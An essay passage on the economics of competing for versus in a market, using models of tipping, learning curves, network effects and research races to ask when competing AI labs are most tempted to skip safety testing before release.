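# Competition to dominate the AI market and the timing of pressure on safety

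## Competing for a market and competing in one

Economists distinguish competition in a market, where several suppliers continue to sell side by side, from competition for a market, where firms compete to become the supplier that nearly all customers use. This difference matters for AI safety because labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, must decide how long to test a model before selling it, and a rival can win customers during that time. How much a lab loses by waiting depends on which kind of competition it faces.

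Hotels in a city compete in the market. They fill their rooms night by night, a guest who dislikes one hotel books another on the next trip, and no owner expects to end up with the only hotel in town. This competition has no end point, though it can intensify. *Dynamic platform competition 'In' and 'For' the market* (Gautier and Poudou, 2025) reviews research finding that hotels in Texas cut their room prices as Airbnb listings multiplied.

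Blu-ray and HD-DVD, the two high-definition disc formats of the 2000s, competed for the market. Nobody wanted a player that could not play the films they liked, so many buyers waited to buy one until they could see which format had won. According to Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance*, the contest ended early in 2008, when the studio Warner Bros. announced it would stop releasing films on HD-DVD. Once one studio after another had dropped the format, an HD-DVD player was close to worthless.

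### From water pipes to software

The American economist Harold Demsetz brought the distinction into modern economics in his 1968 article *Why Regulate Utilities?* He credited it to Edwin Chadwick, an English sanitary reformer who had published it in 1859. *Chadwick and Demsetz on Competition and Regulation* (Crain and Ekelund, 1976) returns to Chadwick's text. Chadwick's bad example was London's water supply, where six companies had competed "within the field" and laid two or three sets of pipes down many of the same streets. Londoners got too little water, much of it unwholesome, while nearly three-fifths of the supply went to waste. His good example was Paris, which merged its gas companies and put the whole supply up for competition, as far as circumstances allowed. Chadwick reported that private customers then paid 30 per cent less and that the shareholders' property gained 24 per cent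 in value. He was campaigning for the scheme, so his figures deserve some caution.

Demsetz argued more generally that where one supplier can serve everybody most cheaply, a government need not regulate its price. It can instead let firms bid for the exclusive right to supply. The winner then faces no competitors, but the bidding has already removed the monopoly profit, provided there are many potential bidders and they cannot easily collude. An Econlib report on a lecture in Demsetz's memory uses the idea's present name, "competition for the market."

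Competition for software markets usually lacks the public safeguards in Chadwick's scheme for gas. In that scheme, a public authority runs the contest, writes the terms and takes "full securities towards the public" for the service over a set period. No authority did this for disc formats, and none does it for most digital products. Customers choose one at a time, no contract sets out what the winner will owe them, and the field does not go back out to tender after ten years. Promises that rivals make about quality or safety while competing bind them only as far as the law and their customers can enforce them.

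### Tipping and the window before it

Tipping is the process by which a small lead reinforces itself until one supplier dominates. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Market tipping* (2025) acknowledges that regulators have no agreed definition, and defines tipping as a shift from competition among many firms to a state in which one or a few dominate and face very little competitive pressure. It lists eleven factors that push a market towards tipping. The central one is the network effect, where a product gains value as more people use it, but the authority doubts that this alone is ever enough. Tipping usually also requires another factor, such as economies of scale, better data, or a high switching cost (what a customer loses in money, effort or stored information by changing supplier). In the authority's case studies, general web search had tipped, but personal social networks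 had not, even though their network effects were as strong as any.

The games consoles of the 1990s show how much one of these factors can matter. Sony charged game developers half the royalty that Nintendo did, and by June 1997 its PlayStation had 285 titles against 17 for the Nintendo 64. Three economists at the University of Chicago, Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Pradeep Chintagunta, built a model of that market and varied how much buyers cared about the choice of games. When buyers cared only a little, the cheaper Nintendo machine ended up with the bigger share, Chicago Booth reports. When they cared a great deal, the market tipped and Sony took about 83 per cent. Expectations had a similar effect, because buyers choose the console they think will get the most games, and developers then make games for it.

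In a winner-take-most outcome like Sony's, the leader ends up with most of the profit and its rivals keep a small remainder. The phrase fits digital markets better than "winner-take-all". A British expert panel wrote in *Unlocking Digital Competition* that in many such markets "a winner will take most of the market".

The pre-tipping window is the period in which a market is likely to tip but either rival could still win it. Both conditions matter because a lead is worth only the customers it brings in today if nobody expects a tip, and the loser has little left to fight for once everybody knows who will win. The economist R. Preston McAfee wrote *Continuing Wars of Attrition* during such a window, when most observers expected either Netscape or Microsoft to take the whole web browser market. Both firms were giving their browsers away, which McAfee thought made sense as long as each had a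 significant chance of winning.

These windows are much easier to date after they close than while they are open, and they can reopen. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority gives the example of the browser market, where the winner innovated less once it had won, which let competitors catch up.

The two kinds of competition can also run side by side, and Gautier and Poudou have a model that pulls them apart. A ride-hailing platform enters a town where taxis already work. Anyone can take a taxi, but only people who have joined the platform, a share α of the population, can order from it. As α grows, the taxi firms have more customers to lose and cut their fares. That is competition in the market, and it strengthens with time. The platform has a further reason to be cheap, since a low fare today brings in members who will pay fares for years. So it stops short of the price p that would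 earn the most now, at the point where

(extra profit per member from a slightly higher price) = −λ × β′(p) × (1 − α)/α

Here λ is the value in future profits of one more member, and β(p) is the rate at which outsiders join. The derivative β′(p) is the change in that rate as the price rises. It is negative, so the right-hand side is positive. The right-hand side measures how much current profit the platform gives up to grow. It is large when almost no one has joined yet and falls to zero as α approaches 1.

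Gautier and Poudou then let the market tip, so that the taxis leave once the platform has enough members. Each new member now brings a monopoly closer, so λ rises, and competition for the market is fiercer before the tip than in a market that never tips. After the tip, the platform's price climbs towards the monopoly level. The model covers only prices, and only the platform looks ahead, so it describes one challenger facing a passive taxi trade rather than two labs competing for the same position. Still, an early release has the same structure as a fare cut, because in both cases the firm gives something up now for customers it hopes to keep.

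### No finishing line

Much of the economics of races is about patents. In the basic model in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, two firms each pay a cost c per unit of time for research, and the first to make the discovery gets a patent worth V. If a firm's chance of making the discovery at a given moment is μ, its expected gain at that moment is μV − c. If the race is worth running for one firm but not for two, and the follower can never overtake, even a tiny head start makes the follower quit at once. If the follower can leap ahead, for instance by finishing a preliminary stage first, the firms compete hard while they are nearly even, and the follower drops out when the gap gets wide.

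Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, assume an indivisible prize and a finishing line. In their model, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and when the rival does make a difference, it is only in the first stage. Doraszelski (2003) points to a family of patent-race models in which a firm's past research does not affect what it does next.

A tipping market differs from all of these in its prize. In those contests, the prize V is known before anyone starts, and half an invention earns nothing. A firm in a tipping market collects part of its prize with each customer it wins, and those customers improve its odds of winning more. The value of the final position depends on how many customers stay, for how long, and at what price. The contest has no defined end, and the winner can later lose its position. BlackBerry had a firm grip on business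 customers until Apple brought out the iPhone, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)*.

*A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993) comes closer to this. Its two firms earn profits from the product market throughout, while their relative position shifts with the effort each puts in. The forces in the model include "endpoint effects that give relief from efforts", which suggests that a firm may work hard partly to reach a position where it no longer has to.

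In a patent race, a week's delay hurts a lab only if it lets a rival finish first. When firms win a market customer by customer, any week of delay may lose a lab some customers, and the loss is greater if those customers would have drawn in others.

### What safety work is and what it costs

Safety work means testing, safeguards, security and delay that lower the chance of harm but take time, use computing power or reduce sales. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described it in general terms as testing a system's safety and security during development, assessing its likely social effects before release, abandoning projects that fall short, and holding a system back until there is evidence that it is safe enough.

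| Part | What the lab does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Measures what a model can do, including dangerous things such as helping with a cyberattack | Staff and computing power; time, if the results have to come in before release |
| Adversarial testing | Sets people or other models to work on making the model misbehave | Scarce experts; more time for repairs and retests |
| Safeguards | Trains the model to refuse harmful requests and filters what goes in and comes out | Computing power on every request; withheld features; customers whom wrong refusals annoy |
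| Security | Protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the systems around them | Staff and money; slower research, because fewer people have access |
| The wait before release | Keeps a finished model off the market while the other work goes on | Sales, and customers who go elsewhere in the meantime |

Competition raises some of these costs more than others. A security engineer's salary is much the same whether the lab has one rival or five. The cost of delaying a release by a month, or of leaving out a popular feature, depends almost entirely on what customers can get elsewhere and whether they will come back. The cost of staff and computing power falls in between, because the lab could have used them to build a better model sooner. Askell and colleagues note that responsible development is especially costly where it is valuable to be first. A lab in a hurry will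 therefore probably shorten its tests before it lays off the people who run them.

Competitive pressure is what a firm gains by being slightly faster or more attractive now, so counting rivals does not measure it. Suppose a lab has finished a model and could spend three more weeks on adversarial testing. The testing and the risk it might uncover are the same whatever the market, but what the lab loses by waiting varies. With no rival in sight, it loses three weeks of extra revenue from the new model. If it has several steady rivals, some customers also try another model during those weeks, and many of them later return. In the period before a market tips toward one dominant firm, the customers who leave may stay away and draw others after them.

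Cutting corners means doing less safety work than the firm would choose if no rival could gain from its delay. What it would choose without that pressure may still fall well short of what the public would want. Setting aside, for the sake of argument, any wish to do good, Askell and colleagues expect that even a lab certain of being first would invest in safety only as far as regulators, liability law and customers reward it. A monopolist can thus be careless without cutting corners in this sense. Slack is freedom from competitive pressure, which a firm may use to improve safety, raise profit or work less hard.

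### Three claims about timing

The argument about when labs are most tempted to compromise on safety rests on three claims, all of which depend on what sort of market AI is. That question is unsettled. In *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, Schrepel and Pentland (2023) thought that the large general models behind chatbots "appear to compete for the market", some types more strongly than others. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority saw a clear risk of the market tipping but could not tell how large that risk was.

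1. Pressure on safety peaks while a tipping market is still open.
2. Pressure may ease once the market has tipped.
3. Pressure stays roughly level where rivalry never ends.

The case for a peak in pressure on safety depends on a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in customers or profit from releasing before a rival. Askell and colleagues concede that AI may not offer one, since later entrants can often learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If so, firms gain little by rushing and the peak is low. When the peak would fall within the window is also unclear, because the platform in the ride-hailing model is most aggressive at the very start, while firms in a patent race compete hardest when they are nearly level.

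Strong rules could also lower the peak in pressure on safety. Drug companies, too, gain from reaching the market early, but they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of failure.

Once a market has tipped to one firm, the pressure to rush may ease, but that does not guarantee more work on safety. Askell and colleagues cite earlier research on endless technology races, in which a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it gets. The winner could use that slack to improve safety, but the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority expects dominant firms to put less into quality and more into defending their position. A lab could therefore stop rushing after it has won and still test no more than before.

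Where rivalry never ends, the pressure on safety can be steady but still high. The gap between labs may stay small for years, which gives each lab a reason to hurry every release. The peak level of pressure doesn't determine which kind of market is worse for safety overall, because moderate pressure over ten years could reduce testing more in total than intense pressure over eighteen months. Rivalry can also improve safety if customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one and prefer the safe one. However, few customers can judge how well a lab has tested its model, while a price or a new feature is easy to see.

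## Why a lead is worth most while the outcome is open

In a market that tips toward one firm, a customer can be worth more than the sale itself. This extra value is usually largest when the rivals are level, shrinks as one pulls ahead, and disappears once the market has tipped.

### How a small lead grows

In a feedback loop, having more users or a better product today makes it easier to gain more tomorrow. The best-known loop comes from network effects. As *Avoiding market dominance* (Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington, 2009) describes it, a larger installed base (the customers who already use a product) attracts more buyers, who enlarge the base again.

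A large network attracts buyers for several reasons. Cabral (2008), in *Dynamic Price Competition with Network Effects*, gives the example of Windows, whose wide use gives a traveller who has it at home a better chance of finding a familiar computer abroad. As with consoles, more owners of Palm pocket organisers attracted more software, which benefited all of them. And when a mobile operator charges less for calls within its own network, belonging to a large network is cheaper than belonging to a small one.

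In many industries, firms learn from experience, so the cost of making one more unit falls as their total past output grows, often by a roughly constant percentage each time that output doubles. *The Economics of Predation* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2014) uses a fall of 25 per cent per doubling in its main example. A unit costs 10 for a firm that has sold nothing, 7.50 after its first sale and 5.63 after its third, and the cost levels off at about 3.25 after the fourteenth. The firm that sells more can therefore undercut its rival and sell even more. Early sales lower costs far more than late ones, since the first sale takes 2.50 off the cost of every later unit and the fourteenth takes off about 0.09.

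Switching costs help a firm keep its existing customers but don't by themselves bring in new ones, so they make a lead last longer without increasing it. Combined with either of the other two mechanisms, though, they make it harder for a laggard to make up for a bad year with a good one. They also make each new customer more valuable, because that customer will probably still be there in a few years.

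Customers die, retire or leave, which always works against the leader because the firm with the most customers has the most to lose. A firm that has the whole market can only lose share. A small lead turns into dominance when the feedback loop brings in customers faster than the leader loses them.

### A market that tips at three

A small example shows how this affects the value of a lead. Firms A and B compete in steps, and one of them wins each step. A's lead is k, so k = 0 is a tie and k = −1 means that A is one step behind. The market tips permanently to A at k = +3 and to B at k = −3.

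With feedback, A's chance of gaining the next step is 0.5 + 0.1k. At a tie it is 50 per cent, and at a lead of two it is 70 per cent. If W(k) is A's chance of finally winning from position k, then

W(k) = (0.5 + 0.1k) × W(k + 1) + (0.5 − 0.1k) × W(k − 1)

with W(3) = 1 and W(−3) = 0. Solving this for the five open positions gives the third column of the table. The fourth column is the stake in the next step: A's chance of final victory if it wins that step, minus its chance if it loses it. The last column gives the same stake when every step is a fair coin toss.

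| A's lead | Chance of gaining the next step | Chance of finally winning | Stake with feedback (points) | Stake without feedback (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 30% | 7% | 24 | 33 |
| −1 | 40% | 24% | 43 | 33 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 51 | 33 |
| 1 | 60% | 76% | 43 | 33 |
| 2 | 70% | 93% | 24 | 33 |
| −3 or 3 | none | 0% or 100% | 0 | 0 |

The stake peaks at a tie because of feedback. Without feedback, the stake is 33 points wherever the firms stand, and it drops to zero when the market tips. Six steps separate certain defeat from certain victory, and their values must add up to 100 points. If every round is a coin toss, each step is worth 16.7 points. Feedback raises the value of the two steps around the tie to 25.6 points each and lowers that of the two outermost steps to 7.3 each. Strengthening the feedback, so that each step of lead adds 15 percentage points instead of 10, raises the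 stake at a tie to 60 points and cuts it to 20 at a lead of two. Halving the feedback gives stakes of 42 and 29.

The next step is worth most to both firms when they are even, rather than just before the market tips, when the leader has one step left to go. A firm that is two steps ahead is already very likely to win, and it still has a 76 per cent chance if it loses the next step. A firm two steps behind has little left to lose. When the two are even, a firm would therefore give up the most to improve its chance at the next step, whether by cutting its price or by skipping a safety test.

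Feedback also shortens the contest. Starting from a tie, the coin-toss market takes nine steps on average to tip, while the market with feedback takes about 5.8. The stakes over all the steps of an average contest add up to 300 points without feedback and about 236 with it, so feedback reduces the total pressure even though it makes the pressure more intense while the contest lasts.

But the firms in this example make no decisions. They cannot cut prices, anticipate what their rival will do or give up, and the prize stays the same no matter how hard they compete. Fuller models are needed to tell whether a lead would still be worth most while the outcome is open if the firms could respond to each other.

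### Two firms on a learning curve

In Besanko and colleagues' model, two firms set prices in every period, each knowing that the other also plans ahead. One buyer arrives per period and buys a unit from either firm or an outside product priced at 10. A firm that makes the sale moves down its learning curve. Each firm then decides whether to stay in the market. A firm that leaves receives a scrap value of 1.5 on average, and a new firm can enter for about 4.5.

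A firm that cared only about today would choose the price at which marginal revenue, mr, equals its unit cost, c. A firm that looks ahead satisfies a longer condition:

mr − c + [U(e₁ + 1, e₂) − U(e₁, e₂)] + r × [U(e₁, e₂) − U(e₁, e₂ + 1)] = 0

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two firms' levels of experience, U is the present value of firm 1's expected future profit, and r is the probability that the rival makes the sale if firm 1 doesn't. The first square bracket is the advantage-building motive, which is what firm 1 gains by moving a step forward. The second is the advantage-denying motive, which is what it gains by keeping its rival from moving forward. The larger these two terms are, the lower the price, and it can fall below cost or even below zero.

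The stakes in the small example split in the same way. At a tie, half of A's 51 points come from taking the lead and half from keeping B from taking it. When A leads by one, most of its 43 points are defensive, with 26 coming from keeping B from drawing level and 17 from getting further ahead.

Besanko and colleagues found three equilibria with the same costs and demand. In each equilibrium, both firms follow the pattern of pricing and quitting that is best for them given what the other does. One equilibrium is aggressive, one is mild and one is in between. The table shows the most likely course of the aggressive equilibrium, along with the leader's price in the mild one. The unit costs follow from the learning curve.

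| Position | Leader's unit cost | Leader's price, aggressive | Follower's price, aggressive | Chance that the follower quits, aggressive | Leader's price, mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, no sales yet | 10.00 | −34.78 | −34.78 | 0% | 5.05 |
| One sale ahead | 7.50 | 0.08 | 3.63 | 22% | 5.34 |
| Two sales ahead | 6.34 | 0.56 | 4.15 | 22% | 5.45 |
| Three sales ahead | 5.63 | 0.80 | 4.41 | 22% | 5.51 |
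| Four sales ahead | 5.13 | 8.62 (rival gone) | none | none | 5.54 (rival still there) |

In the aggressive equilibrium, each firm offers to pay the first buyer almost 35 to take a product that costs 10 to make, because it is competing for a future monopoly. A monopolist at the bottom of the learning curve charges 8.54 for a product that costs it 3.25 to make and makes a sale in about four periods out of five, which is worth roughly 90 at the model's discount rate. Both firms bid away much of that sum in the first period, as Demsetz expected of firms bidding for an exclusive right to supply, but here the first buyer gets the money and later buyers pay the monopoly price.

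After the first sale, the leader keeps its price close to zero, and the follower has a 22 per cent chance of quitting in each period. If the follower wins no sale, it is more likely than not to have quit after three periods. It could instead win a sale, and the market may then mature into a duopoly, but this is much less likely. While the follower survives, prices stay between 0.08 and 1.24 however far ahead the leader gets, so the leader remains under some pressure. Once the follower quits, the price rises tenfold.

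In the mild equilibrium, prices start at 5.05. Both firms again sell below cost, but by about 5 instead of 45. The leader's advantage fades, the follower catches up, and in the long run two mature firms charge 5.24 each. Even here the discount is largest at the start, when the firms are level, and has almost vanished at a lead of three. Being level isn't enough to produce a discount, though, because the mature firms are level too. They have nothing more to learn, so a sale no longer changes their position, and they no longer have that reason to discount.

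Which of these outcomes occurs depends on what the firms expect. If each believes that its rival will quit under pressure, applying pressure is profitable and the rival does quit, but if each expects the other to stay, a discount of that size would only lose money. The height of the peak therefore depends on these expectations as well as on technology and demand. Two firms that believe they are in a winner-take-most market can compete in a way that helps make it one.

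Aggressive equilibria tend to appear when learning is steep, the two products are close substitutes and quitting is easy. Multiple equilibria are common. Besanko and colleagues found as many as 221 for some combinations of costs and demand, although many of them differ only in detail. They found aggressive equilibria even when costs fell by just 1 per cent per doubling, if buyers saw hardly any difference between the products. This qualifies the lesson of the small example, because an early lead can become permanent not only through a steep learning curve but also when a follower expects to lose and leaves.

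The model has only two firms, and Besanko and colleagues suspect that a third would weaken the incentive to drive out a rival. Driving one out is expensive and benefits every surviving firm, so each would rather leave it to another. This incentive may therefore peak at a lower level in a market with four or five serious contenders.

They also asked what would happen if an all-knowing regulator made firms ignore the two forward-looking motives. The aggressive equilibria disappeared, and so did much of the intense early competition, which had benefited consumers. In the main example, consumers are far worse off with the monopolist in the long run, but their total discounted gain is almost as high in the aggressive equilibrium (104) as in the mild one (109).

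### Networks that gain and lose customers

A network is a harder thing to win for good, because its members keep leaving. In Cabral's model one customer dies in each period and a new one is born, who chooses between two networks and stays for life. The firms compete for that newcomer with a joining price, and they earn more later from the members they have. Each sets its price according to

p(i) = h(i) − w(i)

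where i is the size of its network. The term h(i) is the mark-up it can charge because people want to join, and it rises with size. The term w(i) is what one more member adds to its future profit. Cabral calls collecting the mark-up harvesting and giving some of it up investing.

In Cabral's simulations, small and large networks charge the most and networks of similar size charge the least. A very large network has a lot to harvest. A very small one has hardly anything to harvest, but it also has little reason to invest, because one more member barely improves its prospects. Middling networks invest heavily because one more member changes their prospects most. The small example peaked at the same point, but here the firms choose their own prices. Cabral shows the U shape only by computation and says he was unable to prove it.

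He proved, though only for firms that give the future little weight, that a lead tends to widen near equality if network effects are strong enough, and that it tends to shrink near monopoly because the large network loses more members than it can replace. In his simulation with strong network effects, one network has about 80 per cent of the market and the other about 20 most of the time. With effects half as strong, leads shrink even near equality, so a network effect can exist without tipping the market towards one firm.

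These results depend on Cabral's assumptions that buyers choose a network partly for the size they expect it to have later, and that every buyer joins one of the two networks. He notes that the second assumption exaggerates the power of a large network, since real customers can also join neither. If buyers in the model could too, the high prices at the top end would probably fall, which would flatten one arm of the U.

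Chen and colleagues model the small firm differently. Two firms can agree to make their products compatible, so that each firm's customers also benefit from the other's customers. Firms of similar size do so because compatibility enlarges the whole market. A firm that gets well ahead may refuse, because compatibility would give its rival the benefit of its larger customer base. The smaller firm then cuts its price sharply to close the gap and restore the agreement, which is often enough to prevent dominance. Buyers in this model consider only present benefits, and compatibility costs nothing to introduce or withdraw. Where compatibility is technically easy and benefits both firms, a market with network effects may never reach the stage at which a small lead decides which firm dominates.

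Unlike the fixed 100-point prize in the small example, the total profit available to two firms can shrink when they compete. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 and two rivals would earn 30 each. The incumbent stands to lose 70 if a challenger enters, while the challenger stands to gain 30. Economists call this the efficiency effect, and it gives the leader more reason than the follower to compete for the next customer. In Cabral's network model, it helps explain why leads widen when firms are nearly equal. The pressure on the two firms may therefore differ, since the one slightly ahead has more to protect.

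### Wars over who is first

Price wars can also break out when firms are nearly equal even without a feedback loop. In May 2012 Airbus accused Boeing of trying to start one after Boeing pledged to win back half the market. According to a CNN report, General Motors once held on to first place by selling cars at no profit. Cabral (2014) builds on such stories in *We're Number 1*, with a model in which managers like being the market leader for its own sake.

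Let θ be the value a manager puts on leading. A firm with more than half the customers gets +θ, the other gets −θ, and at an exact tie both get zero. The model has no network effects, learning or economies of scale. In the simplest case, where the firms care only about the present, price falls below its ordinary level only when the firms are tied or one customer away from a tie, because only then can a single sale affect who leads. At a tie, price falls by θ, so with θ = 1 and an ordinary price of 1.25, both firms charge 0.25.

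When managers also care about the future, the follower knows that catching up means entering a price war with a leader determined to stay first. Its prospects get worse as it approaches equality, so it charges more and stays behind. This softer competition can raise profits enough to leave shareholders better off, even though they don't care about rank.

The result depends on rank having value in itself and on that value changing suddenly at a market share of 50 per cent. When Cabral made the benefit of leading grow gradually, the price cuts became smaller and spread over a wider range. When he assumed that buyers, rather than managers, cared about which firm led, the dip in each firm's price disappeared and the leader could charge more than the follower.

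The wars over leadership also recur, because nothing in this model keeps a lead growing. Customers drift towards an even split, and the firms end up nearly level again. Under increasing returns, one firm tends to stay dominant for a long time, and wars are rare. A tipping market therefore concentrates its pressure in one episode, while a market in which firms merely want to be first can have many smaller episodes. During a price war, an outside observer could easily mistake one kind of market for the other.

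### Laggards who give up

Models of research races offer a check on these results, because the firms in them choose how hard to work instead of what to charge. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) combined luck in research with rivals who respond to each other as the race goes on, two features that most earlier models had treated separately. In its main model, effort rises as the gap between the rivals narrows, and the leader works harder than the follower.

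*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) describes an earlier version of the idea, a tug-of-war in which the prize goes to the first player to get a set number of stages ahead. Both players compete vigorously when they are close and ease off markedly once one of them leads, and from then on the leader is very likely to win. The rules do not favour the leader, and similar rules gave a flat stake of 33 points in the coin-toss version of the small example. But players in the tug-of-war choose their effort. If the leader works harder than the follower, its lead tends to grow, even without feedback in the rules.

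Whether the follower quits depends on whether the model includes chance. In the races without chance that Vickers modelled with Harris, how far behind a player must be before it quits depends on the distance from the finish and on how much each side values the prize, how patient it is and how good it is at research. When the model includes chance, both players keep making some effort until the prize is won, because a run of luck might still put the follower ahead. Even so, falling behind pushes a player towards giving up, which economists call the discouragement effect. Cao (2014) shows in *Racing under uncertainty* that this effect also holds for a wider class of cost functions.

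Konrad and Kovenock (2005), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, modelled a contest without chance, in which the bigger spender wins each battle. Effort then concentrates in at most two neighbouring positions, which they call tipping states, and the players hardly fight elsewhere. Where those positions lie depends on the contestants. In a tug-of-war over twenty steps with equal prizes, the advantage changes hands in the middle, at step 10. If one side values the prize twice as highly and each battle's delay reduces the prize's value by 10 per cent, their formula moves that point to step 14, four steps closer to the weaker side's goal. A contest is even in this sense when the odds are balanced. Market shares can be a poor guide to that, because a small firm with a rich parent may have the same odds as a much larger rival.

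In some other race models, competition peaks at a different point. *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models two firms that innovate repeatedly, with no finish line. Competition is not generally fiercest when they are closest. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to have a chance of leaving its rival behind for good, and a firm that is behind invests to stop its position getting worse. Doraszelski reached a similar conclusion with a model in which knowledge accumulates. Past research keeps improving a firm's chance of a discovery, so the firm with more knowledge can do less, and eventually the follower works harder than the leader.

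He had real cases in mind. When the start-up Transmeta unveiled a chip in 2000 that used much less power than Intel's, Intel promised to match it by the first half of 2001. After a private company, Celera Genomics, challenged the Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003. Neither Intel nor the project gave way. If AI labs are more like these two, the pressure on safety will not simply fall as one lab pulls ahead.

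The deeper disagreement is over what a lead does. If a lead makes the next step easier or persuades the rival to quit, the first serious lead nearly decides the race, so firms compete hardest before anyone has one. If it only gives the leader a stock of knowledge to rely on, the follower still has good reason to compete. Hörner's race suggests that a leader may also increase its effort because lasting leadership is within reach. The small example assumes the first kind of lead, so its peak at the tie is only as reliable as that assumption.

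Laboratory experiments support the prediction that effort peaks when competitors are level better than the prediction that followers give up. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired people anonymously in patent races and varied who started ahead. Average effort was highest among players who were tied. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model directly and found only limited support for it. Investment mostly did not vary with the gap as predicted, leaders did not invest more than followers who were not far behind, and the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. If firms behave like Zizzo's subjects, a lead of a step or two relieves competitive pressure less than the theory predicts, because the follower is still investing.

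## How competitive pressure reduces safety work

In most of these models, firms compete on price or research effort, but a lab can also compete by testing less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many of the potential harms then fall on people outside the company.

### A shortcut in the market that tips at three

Suppose again that the market tips when one firm gets three steps ahead, and that the final winner earns a prize of 100. Before each step, either firm can skip some safety work to raise its chance of gaining that step by 5 percentage points. This shortcut is worth 5 per cent of the stake, which is the difference in the firm's expected prize between gaining the step and losing it. At a tie the stake is 51.2, so the shortcut is worth 2.56. It is worth 2.13 when the firms are one step apart, 1.22 when they are two steps apart, and nothing after the market tips.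 The shortcut is worth the same to the leader and the follower, because whatever one gains the other loses.

Now suppose two firms compete in the market indefinitely. The winner of each round earns 33.3 more than the loser, and both start the next round level. The same shortcut is worth 1.67 to them in every round.

Suppose a shortcut's expected harm to the firm is 2, meaning the chance of an accident times what the firm itself would lose in fines, repairs and lawsuits. The endless rivals never take the shortcut, because they would gain only 1.67 from it. Firms in the tipping market take it whenever they are level or one step apart. If the expected harm is only 1.5, the endless rivals take the shortcut in every round, while firms in the tipping market still avoid it once the gap reaches two steps.

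| Expected cost of a shortcut to the firm | Shortcuts per firm, tipping market | Shortcuts per firm, endless rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2.56 | None | None |
| 2.13 to 2.56 | About 2, all at a tie | None |
| 1.67 to 2.13 | About 4.3, at a tie or one step apart | None |
| 1.22 to 1.67 | About 4.3, at a tie or one step apart | One in every round |
| Below 1.22 | About 5.8, until the market tips | One in every round |

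The counts are averages for a contest that starts level. Both firms take shortcuts in the same positions, so their 5-point gains cancel and leave the odds unchanged. Each firm still bears the downsides of its shortcuts, but a firm that stopped alone would reduce its own odds. The counts are also made separately for each step. If the firms considered the downsides of later shortcuts, the follower would be slightly less eager to draw level and the leader slightly more eager to pull away.

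Neither kind of market is safer in general. At a cost of 2, the tipping market produces about four shortcuts per firm, while the endless rivalry produces none. At a cost of 1.5, the endless rivals have taken more shortcuts by the fifth round, and they keep taking them. The comparison also depends on the assumed value of 33.3 per round. If each round were worth twice as much, the endless rivals would accept any cost up to 3.33, which is more than firms in the tipping market accept even when tied. Real labs can also choose how much testing to skip, so endless rivals facing a cost of 2 would probably skip a little each round rather than none.

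The public's loss may be many times the firm's. A liability law that made the firm pay more would move both markets up the table. Firms in the endless rivalry would stop cutting corners at 1.67, but those in the tipping market would stop only at 2.56. A penalty large enough to prevent corner-cutting in a settled rivalry can therefore be too small while firms are still competing to dominate the market.

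### A race decided by one draw

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version in *AI and Society*, 2016) is the starting point of the literature on AI races. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. With probability s its AI works, which is worth 1 to the team, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams and ranges from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

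When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable one wins, and its safety level is

s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

where Δ is its lead over the second team. The leader takes just enough risk to leave the second team with nothing to gain by taking more. If e = 1, a lead of 0.8 means a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means a 90 per cent chance. Close races are the dangerous ones here, as in the three-step market.

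The danger also depends on the number of teams and how much they know. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, assuming full enmity between teams (e = 1) and a spread of capability twice the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions (μ = 2).

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
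| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make matters worse. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are in the race. Knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger because a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take risks that it would otherwise lack. In the tipping market, firms can usually see each other's sales, so they are closer to the bottom row of the table.

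*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies states racing to use a dangerous military technology. It finds that these races are usually more dangerous when they are decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance gives a much larger chance of victory. Feedback makes a market more decisive in the same sense.

### Releasing now or testing first

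Labs also choose when to release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each have a new AI technology and two periods in which to release it. A technology is unsafe with probability λ. A safe one earns a firm 1 per period if the firm has the market to itself, while an unsafe one costs the firm L in liability. A firm that releases in the first period learns whether its technology is safe and withdraws it if not. A firm that waits runs a private beta test instead, which catches an unsafe technology with probability β. If its rival released a safe technology in the first period, the rival keeps a share k of the second-period market, which is more than half, and the firm that waited gets 1 − k.

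The share k reflects the kind of competition. When k is close to one half, customers come back as soon as the second firm has a product to offer, as they do in a settled rivalry. When k is close to 1, the market is winner-take-most, and a firm that spends the first period testing loses most of it.

Suppose first that the beta test is perfect. Two quantities then decide what happens:

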